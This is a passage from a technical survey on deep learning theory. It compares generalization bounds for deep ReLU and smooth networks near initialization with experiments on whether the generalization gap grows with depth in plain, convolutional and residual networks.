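The proofs also assume that the features separate the training data with a margin. With labels $y_i=\pm1$, some unit vector $u$ must satisfy $y_i\,\nabla f_{w_0}(x_i)\cdot u\ge\gamma$ for every training example. In this section $\gamma$ is this NTK margin, not the margin of the trained network's scores. Moving the weights a distance $2\ln T/\gamma$ along $u$, where $T$ is the number of training steps, puts every output at least $\ln T$ on the correct side, even if the actual change is only half what the linear approximation predicts. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is then at most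 $1/T$. So some network that fits the data lies within about $1/\gamma$ of the initial weights, up to logarithmic factors.

### From $4^L$ to $L^6$

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, bounded the error rate after gradient descent by twice the training loss plus, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\frac{4^LL^2}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac hn},\;\;\frac{L^{3/2}}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\frac{L^{11/3}}{\gamma^{4/3}h^{1/6}}\right\}.$$

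The first expression is the 2017 covering bound with the initial weights as reference matrices. The initial spectral norms are very likely at most 3 and the trained ones at most 4, which gives $4^L$. The second expression adds the complexity of the linearized network to the error of the linear approximation. For a fixed width, that error does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the first expression eventually becomes smaller, but only when $n$ is very large. The theorem requires a width of about $L^{22}/\gamma^8$, which is $10^{22}$ for ten layers even if $\gamma=1$. At that width, the first expression falls below 1 only beyond $10^{38}$ examples.

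Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential altogether for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once. Each example is then new to the network when it arrives, so the loss on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and no bound over a class is needed. If each layer of the linearized network may move by $\rho$, which needs to be about $1/\gamma$, the expected error is at most

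$$\frac{8L^2\rho^2}{n}+\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}n+24\,\hat R_{\text{lin}},$$

where $\hat R_{\text{lin}}$ is the smallest training loss the linearized network can reach. With ten layers and $\rho=10$, the first term falls to 0.1 at 800,000 examples.

For smooth activations, Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, used algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single example. If a network with small training loss lies at distance $\rho$ from the start, and the gradient there has length at most $G_0$, they bound the expected gap by

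$$\frac{9\rho^2\,(G_0+\tfrac14)^2}{n}.$$

This formula has no explicit depth factor. Depth enters through $G_0$, which Taheri and colleagues estimate by allowing a constant factor of growth per layer. This gives $G_0\le e^{O(L)}$, so the bound becomes $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma^2n)$.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, by Li, Guo, Lei and Ying, replaces the exponential with a polynomial and keeps the rate $1/n$. For ReLU networks, the expected loss, averaged over the steps of training, is at most of order

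$$\frac{L^6}{\gamma^2n},$$

up to logarithms. If the constant in $e^{O(L)}$ were 1, $L^6$ would be the smaller factor only from 17 layers on.

### Why random layers do not amplify signals

Ten layers with the common ReLU initialization amplify a signal by far less than their spectral norm product of 33,000, because each layer, on average, preserves the squared length of its input exactly. If a layer has input $v$ and independent Gaussian weights of variance $2/h$, the input to each of its $h$ units is Gaussian with variance $2\|v\|^2/h$. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, so the average squared output is $\|v\|^2/h$ per unit and $\|v\|^2$ for all $h$ units together.

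The actual squared length has a relative variation of about $\sqrt{5/h}$, or 7% at width 1,000. Each layer has its own random weights, so these deviations partly cancel, and they add up to about 22% over ten layers.

When a disturbance $v$ enters at a middle layer, the signal $z$ rather than $v$ determines which ReLUs are on, but the average is the same. Reversing the sign of a unit's weights $a$ switches the unit between on and off but leaves $(a\cdot v)^2$ unchanged, so the units that are on contribute half of the total on average, whatever the angle between $v$ and $z$.

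A bound must also cover the worst disturbance. Li, Guo, Lei and Ying show that, for a given input, any stack of layers after the first stretches every vector at initialization by a factor of at most order $L\sqrt{\ln h}$. They first prove a constant limit on the stretch for all vectors with at most about $h/(L^2\ln h)$ nonzero coordinates. Any other vector can be split into about $L^2\ln h$ such pieces, and the limit grows with the square root of the number of pieces.

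### What training can change

These properties hold at the start, and the proof has to show that training preserves them. Let $\bar w$ be the nearby network with small training loss, and $\eta$ the step size. Since the network is almost linear in its weights, each step satisfies

$$\|w_{t+1}-\bar w\|^2\;\le\;\|w_t-\bar w\|^2-\eta\,\hat R(w_t)+3\eta\,\hat R(\bar w).$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps shows that the squared distance to $\bar w$ never exceeds

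$$F=\|w_0-\bar w\|^2+3\eta T\,\hat R(\bar w),$$

and that the training losses add up to at most $F/\eta$. Because $\hat R(\bar w)$ is at most $1/T$, the weights stay within about $1/\gamma$ of the start.

Few ReLUs can then switch on or off for a given input. At the start, the input to each unit is roughly a standard Gaussian number, so about $h\kappa$ units in a layer lie within a small distance $\kappa$ of zero. Any other unit needs a shift of more than $\kappa$ to switch. If the weights move by $\rho$, the squared shifts in a layer add up to at most about $L^4\rho^2$, so at most $L^4\rho^2/\kappa^2$ of these units can switch. The two counts are equal at

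$$\kappa=\left(\frac{L^4\rho^2}{h}\right)^{1/3},$$

which is also roughly the largest fraction of units that can switch. For $L=\rho=10$, it is 1% at a width of $10^{12}$. At a width of one million it reaches 100%, and the argument says nothing.

The remaining step is to bound the change in the output. If every matrix changes by at most about $1/L^2$ of its norm, the changes in the layers above a disturbance multiply its growth by at most about $(1+1/L)^L$, a factor that also appears in the PAC-Bayes proof of 2017. A disturbance can therefore still grow only by about $L$ before it reaches the output. The changes in $L$ layers add up, so the output moves by at most about $L^2\rho$. This means that near the starting weights, the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights is of order $L^2$, up to logarithms.

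All of this must also hold for new inputs. Li, Guo, Lei and Ying cover the sphere of possible inputs with a grid so fine that differences between neighbouring points stay small even when amplified exponentially. The number of grid points is exponential in $L$, but the required width depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is of order $dL$ for $d$ input coordinates.

### Where the sixth power comes from

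The Rademacher complexity of the networks that gradient descent can reach is of order $\sqrt{F/n}$, which does not depend on $L$. This is partly due to a symmetric initialization. Each unit in the last hidden layer has a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight, so the initial network outputs zero, and changes in lower layers have no effect on the output at first. The initial gradient therefore has length at most $\sqrt2$ at any depth, and the margin condition concerns only the last hidden layer. Li, Guo, Lei and Ying remark that other initializations would not affect their main results.

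To get the rate $1/n$, they use an inequality that squares the complexity but adds the largest possible loss divided by $n$. They bound that loss by $L^4F$, the square of the largest change in the output. The class of networks must not depend on the training data, so $F$ now contains the expected loss of $\bar w$ in place of its training loss, and it grows to about $1/\gamma^2+L^2/\gamma$. The result is

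$$\frac{L^4}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{L^6}{\gamma n},$$

which they round up to $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$.

This proof can give a lower power of depth than the sixth. The logistic loss grows only linearly with the output, so the largest loss is at most of order $L^2\sqrt F$. Using this in place of $L^4F$ lowers the final bound to at most order $L^3/(\gamma^2n)$.

For regression with squared loss, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a rate that does not contain $L$. The expected loss exceeds the best possible value by order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+c)}$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the target function relative to the kernel and $c$, between 0 and 1, measures the capacity of the kernel. This is the best rate that kernel methods achieve. The required width does depend on depth, but it is polynomial in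 $L$, $n$ and $d$, whereas an earlier analysis needed exponential width. The kernel also depends on the network's depth, so adding layers can change $\beta$ and $c$, as well as the margin $\gamma$ in the bounds for classification.

### The price in width

The table shows how the number of examples needed for a given error grows with depth if $\gamma$ and the width stay fixed, leaving out constants and logarithms.

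| Result | Activation | Examples needed | Width required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first expression | ReLU | $16^LL^4$ | $L^{22}/\gamma^8$ |
| Chen and colleagues, second expression | ReLU | $L^3$ | $L^{22}/\gamma^8$, more for small errors |
| Chen and colleagues, each example used once | ReLU | $L^2$ | $L^{22}/\gamma^8$ |
| Taheri and colleagues | Smooth | $e^{O(L)}$ | $(1/\gamma)^{6L+4}$ |
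| Li, Guo, Lei and Ying | ReLU | $L^6$ | $n^3dL^{16}/\gamma^8$ |

In their comparison, Li, Guo, Lei and Ying give a width of $L^{16}/\gamma^8$, which is enough only for the guarantee on the training loss. For ten layers and $\gamma=0.1$, this is $10^{24}$ units per layer. Their guarantee on new data requires a width $n^3d$ times larger, or about $4\times10^{41}$ units per layer for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

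At such widths, the approximation error in the older bound's second expression is negligible. This leaves $L^{3/2}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, so the older bound is also polynomial in depth. The new bound is smaller only if $n$ exceeds $L^9/\gamma^2$, which is $10^{11}$ examples for ten layers and $\gamma=0.1$. Its main advantage is therefore that it shrinks faster as $n$ grows.

All these results depend heavily on the margin condition. Chen and colleagues also tried a much weaker assumption, that examples with different labels are some minimum distance apart. Under this assumption, the layers may have to move a distance of order $n^{3/2}$, and the bounds on the test error become vacuous. This is unavoidable, because random labels can also satisfy the assumption.

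### How far does real training move?

Taheri and colleagues report that in their experiments the distance from initialization stayed roughly constant as networks became wider, and sometimes fell. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that networks of ordinary width stay close enough to initialization for the proofs to apply.

The proof for ReLU networks allows each weight matrix to change by about $1/L^2$ of its norm, before constants and logarithms, which is 4% for five layers. Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on MNIST suggest that some networks change more than this. When they trained five-layer networks on one example at a time, the product of the layers' spectral norms grew about as fast as the training set size $n$, so a training set 16 times larger raised each layer's norm by a factor of about 1.7 on average. With 32 examples per update, the norms grew much less.

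In the same experiments, the weights' distance from initialization grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, although a fixed NTK margin would allow only logarithmic growth. If this is because the margin shrinks as examples are added, then $1/\gamma^2$ grows as $n^{0.8}$, and a bound of the form $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$ falls only as $n^{-0.2}$.

Gradient descent can also need fewer examples when it moves the weights far from initialization. In the noisy XOR problem, the label depends on two of $d$ input coordinates and the others are noise. The NTK margin is of order $1/d$, so the bounds near initialization require about $d^2$ examples. Li, Guo, Lei and Ying trained two-layer networks of width 128 on this problem and measured a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$, as their theory predicts. Taheri and colleagues use a much larger step size, equal to the width, and prove that a network with one hidden layer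 and a quadratic activation classifies all new inputs correctly after about $\ln d$ steps, using about $d$ examples. For $d=1{,}000$, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million. This result covers only a shallow network, and Li, Guo, Lei and Ying leave open whether the Lipschitz constant of a deep network stays polynomial in $L$ that far from initialization.

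## Does the measured generalization gap grow with depth as the bounds predict?

Long and Sedghi claim that linear growth with depth fits practice better than exponential growth, but their experiments used ten-layer networks and so could not test this. The BERT Miniatures comparison varied depth but measured a factor in the bound rather than the generalization gap. Testing the claim requires networks of different depths that all fit their training data, since a very deep network can do badly on new data simply because it is hard to train. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) trained plain fully connected networks of 200 to 500 layers on part of MNIST, and the range of initial weights that led to high training accuracy narrowed as depth increased.

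### Ten thousand plain networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of street-level photos of house numbers. They chose three settings each for depth, width, dropout, batch size, learning rate, weight decay and optimizer, and trained a network for each of the 2,187 combinations. Training stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01, when training accuracy was above 99%, so the generalization gap nearly equaled the test error. The networks had no residual connections. Each had 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutions, followed by one final convolution, for a total of 7, 13 or 25 layers.

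Jiang and colleagues compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation. This coefficient is the share of network pairs in which the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap, so it runs from −1 to 1. For depth, they compared only networks with the same values of the other six settings and averaged the results. Without this restriction, a measure that reflected only depth would still score 0.36 over the whole collection.

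Deeper networks usually had smaller generalization gaps. Ranking the networks from deepest to shallowest gives a rank correlation coefficient of 0.909 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on SVHN, so the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of CIFAR-10 pairs and every SVHN pair. When training on CIFAR-10 stopped earlier, at a cross-entropy of 0.1, the share was still about 88%.

The table shows how several measures did on CIFAR-10 when only one setting changed.

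| Measure | Depth | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of squared spectral norms | −0.909 | −0.722 | −0.142 |
| Product of squared Frobenius norms | −0.909 | 0.538 | 0.731 |
| $L$ times the geometric mean of squared Frobenius norms | 0.913 | 0.538 | 0.731 |
| Squared spectral distances from initialization, added up | 0.738 | −0.568 | −0.182 |
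| Path norm (with squared weights) | 0.925 | 0.216 | 0.195 |
| Sensitivity to noise in proportion to each weight | 0.896 | 0.505 | 0.147 |

A rank correlation depends only on order, so $L$ and $2^L$ both score −0.909 for depth. These results are therefore equally strong evidence against linear and exponential growth, at least as predictions of the direction of change. Linear growth is closer only in size, because from 7 to 25 layers $L$ grows by a factor of 3.6 and $2^L$ by a factor of 262,144, while the measured gap usually shrank.

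The Frobenius norms do contain useful information, since at fixed depth their product correlates well with the gap when weight decay changes. Replacing the product with $L$ times the geometric mean leaves the ranking at fixed depth unchanged but changes the score for depth from −0.909 to 0.913. The positive score means that this quantity usually fell as the networks got deeper, while the product rose. The typical squared norm of a layer therefore shrank faster than the number of layers grew.

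The sum over layers of the squared distances from initialization also tended to fall with depth. This is encouraging for Long and Sedghi's bound but doesn't test it, because their $\beta$ sums the unsquared distances and the bound also contains the number of weights, $W$. At fixed width, going from two blocks to eight multiplies $W$ by about six, so $W\beta$ would shrink only if $\beta$ fell by more than that factor. The rank correlations don't show whether it did.

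The deeper networks' smaller gaps may also be partly due to larger image patches. Each block begins with a convolution that halves the resolution, so adding blocks increases how much of the image each score depends on. By the usual calculation, a two-block network averages scores from patches of 7 by 7 pixels, and a four-block network from patches of 31 by 31.

### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) object that averaging over settings can hide failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*). They trained similar plain networks with two to six blocks, also on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using between 6,250 and 50,000 training images. They ran each of 1,000 combinations of settings ten times, without dropout or weight decay.

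Each test by Dziugaite and colleagues changes one setting, such as the number of blocks from three to four, and keeps the rest fixed. The sign error is the share of pairs of networks for which a measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the gap, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ clearly. They discarded differences too small to separate from the noise of a finite test set, then judged each of 24 measures by its worst test result instead of its average.

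Every measure had a test in which it was always wrong, and this was also true when only depth changed. The number of parameters always rises with depth, so this measure is wrong exactly when the gap falls. In at least one test, then, adding blocks reduced the gap in every pair that counted. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth changed, so the gap cannot have grown with depth in much more than half of the comparisons.

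On SVHN alone, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth. Most of the failures of a PAC-Bayes measure based on sensitivity to noise came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily. The PAC-Bayes measure predicted well from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Jiang and colleagues had found several measures that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, but most of their networks used dropout. The relationship between norms and the gap may depend on the training recipe.

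### Deeper plain networks

*Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler, 2020) reports the opposite trend in some plain networks. The convolutional layers in these networks all keep the full resolution, and the network averages over the image only at the end. The researchers trained the networks on 2, 5 and 10 classes from CIFAR-10, with images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, and from a 32-by-32-pixel version of ImageNet.

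Training accuracy reached 100% as depth increased, but test accuracy fell beyond a critical depth, sharply on CIFAR-10. It approached the accuracy of a wide fully connected network and sometimes dropped below it. While training accuracy stays at 100%, any fall in test accuracy widens the generalization gap. With ten classes, the networks had barely reached 100% training accuracy, so Nichani and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks twice as wide and found the same decline.

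The gap can therefore shrink or grow as plain networks get deeper. The two studies differ in regularization as well as downsampling, so they don't isolate the cause.

### Residual networks

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Dziugaite and colleagues included residual networks. Dziugaite and colleagues left them out because it was unclear whether many of the bounds apply to them. Nichani and colleagues trained residual networks with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a squared loss and randomly cropped and flipped images. At widths of 16, 32 and 64 channels, all the networks reached a training loss near zero, so the gap between test and training loss followed the test loss, which first fell with depth and then rose. Wider networks, by contrast, had lower test error.

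With only eight channels, the training loss stayed above zero even in deep networks, and the test loss fell and then levelled off as depth increased. Nichani and colleagues point out that well-known results in which depth keeps helping, such as those for the EfficientNet image classifiers, also come from networks that don't fit their training data perfectly.

The rise in test loss also comes partly from where the layers were added. Beyond 34 layers, all the extra blocks went into the third of the network's four stages. In a separate comparison, adding blocks to the third stage gave a higher test loss than adding them to the first.

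More recently, Huang and colleagues trained residual networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The generalization gap levelled off rather than increasing with the number of layers, in line with their bound. Their model scales down the residual branches as depth increases, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary residual networks.

### Why a bound can grow while the gap does not

An upper bound can still be valid when it moves in the opposite direction from the gap. If the bound rises from 46 to 92 while the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the theorem holds in both cases, but the bound does not explain the effect of depth.

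A uniform bound covers every network in a class, including the one with the largest generalization gap. If the class allows layers that pass their input on unchanged, a deeper class contains every function in the shallower one, so the largest gap cannot shrink as layers are added. The trained network's gap can shrink, because training returns one particular network, which may generalize better when there are more layers. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) gives an example using products of matrices, where random weights are drawn until they fit the training data, without gradient descent. The solutions generalized better as the number of matrices increased.

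Nichani and colleagues analyse a case in which the class does not grow at all. Without activation functions, a convolutional network of any depth computes a linear function of the pixels. In the limit of infinite width, training amounts to regression with the kernel $x^\top\Theta_Lx'$, and depth affects only the matrix $\Theta_L$, which determines the linear functions that training favours. For a row of pixels and kernels of width 3, each layer changes the matrix, up to a constant, by

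$$\Theta_L(i,j)=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\Theta_{L-1}(i+k,\,j+k),$$

with zeros beyond the edges. If the network ends by averaging over all positions, $\Theta_0$ has a 1 in every entry, so it uses only the average brightness. Each added layer sums along the diagonals. The entries for distant pixels lie on short diagonals, which lose more at the edges, so they fall behind. In a row of 28 pixels, a hundred layers reduce the entries for pixels 20 places apart to about 2% of those on the main diagonal, while the entries for neighbouring pixels keep about 97%. At infinite depth only the main diagonal remains, and the kernel ignores all relationships between pixels.

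An intermediate depth combines nearby pixels, which suits images. When Nichani and colleagues used these kernels to tell handwritten zeros from ones with ten training examples, the test loss was again U-shaped. It was lowest near the depth at which $\Theta_L$ was most closely aligned with the correct predictor. A bound that depends only on the class of linear functions would be the same at every depth, so it could not predict this U shape.

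Sonoda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, their measure of a class's richness stays bounded or grows only logarithmically with depth, for example when the layers shrink distances. Where it does grow, they balance that growth against how much better deeper networks can approximate the target, and the best depth then increases with the number of examples. The residual networks of Nichani and colleagues fit this pattern. Their test loss rose with depth on 5,000 training images but fell before rising on 25,000, although the smaller experiment used a single run per depth.

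The generalization gap does not always grow with the number of parameters. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studied networks with one and two hidden layers, as well as convolutional networks. When the networks could learn the underlying rule, the gap approached a constant as the total number of parameters grew while the width of the last layer stayed fixed.

### Why the right trend does not make a bound tight

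Rank correlation doesn't measure how tight a bound is, since multiplying a measure by a billion or taking its logarithm leaves the correlation unchanged. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, $1/L$ ranks the depths perfectly on SVHN, but it is not a bound. Likewise, a high correlation for the path norm doesn't make a vacuous bound useful. A non-vacuous bound could also rank the depths incorrectly. The bound that Jiang and colleagues derive from the VC dimension moves in the wrong direction with depth and is also vacuous, with a value of about 11 million for their smallest network on CIFAR-10.

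Dziugaite and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the gap, not just its direction, by fitting a scale and an offset for each measure. Many measures then had a lower worst-case error than a constant prediction, and those based on the path norm or on sensitivity to noise were among the best. But the fit uses measured test errors, so the result is a forecast based on held-out data, not a bound.

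A bound can also lie close to the gap without accounting for depth. *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (2026) studies networks that can stop at an intermediate layer when an input is easy. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 1.8% and the bound 2.7% at an average exit depth of 2.1, and the gap was 2.4% and the bound 3.8% at an average of 3.4. The paper attributes the trend to the entropy of the exit depth, which measures how much the depth varies between inputs, but the network that always used its full depth had zero entropy and the largest gap. These comparisons are between exit rules, so they don't measure the effect of adding layers to a network.
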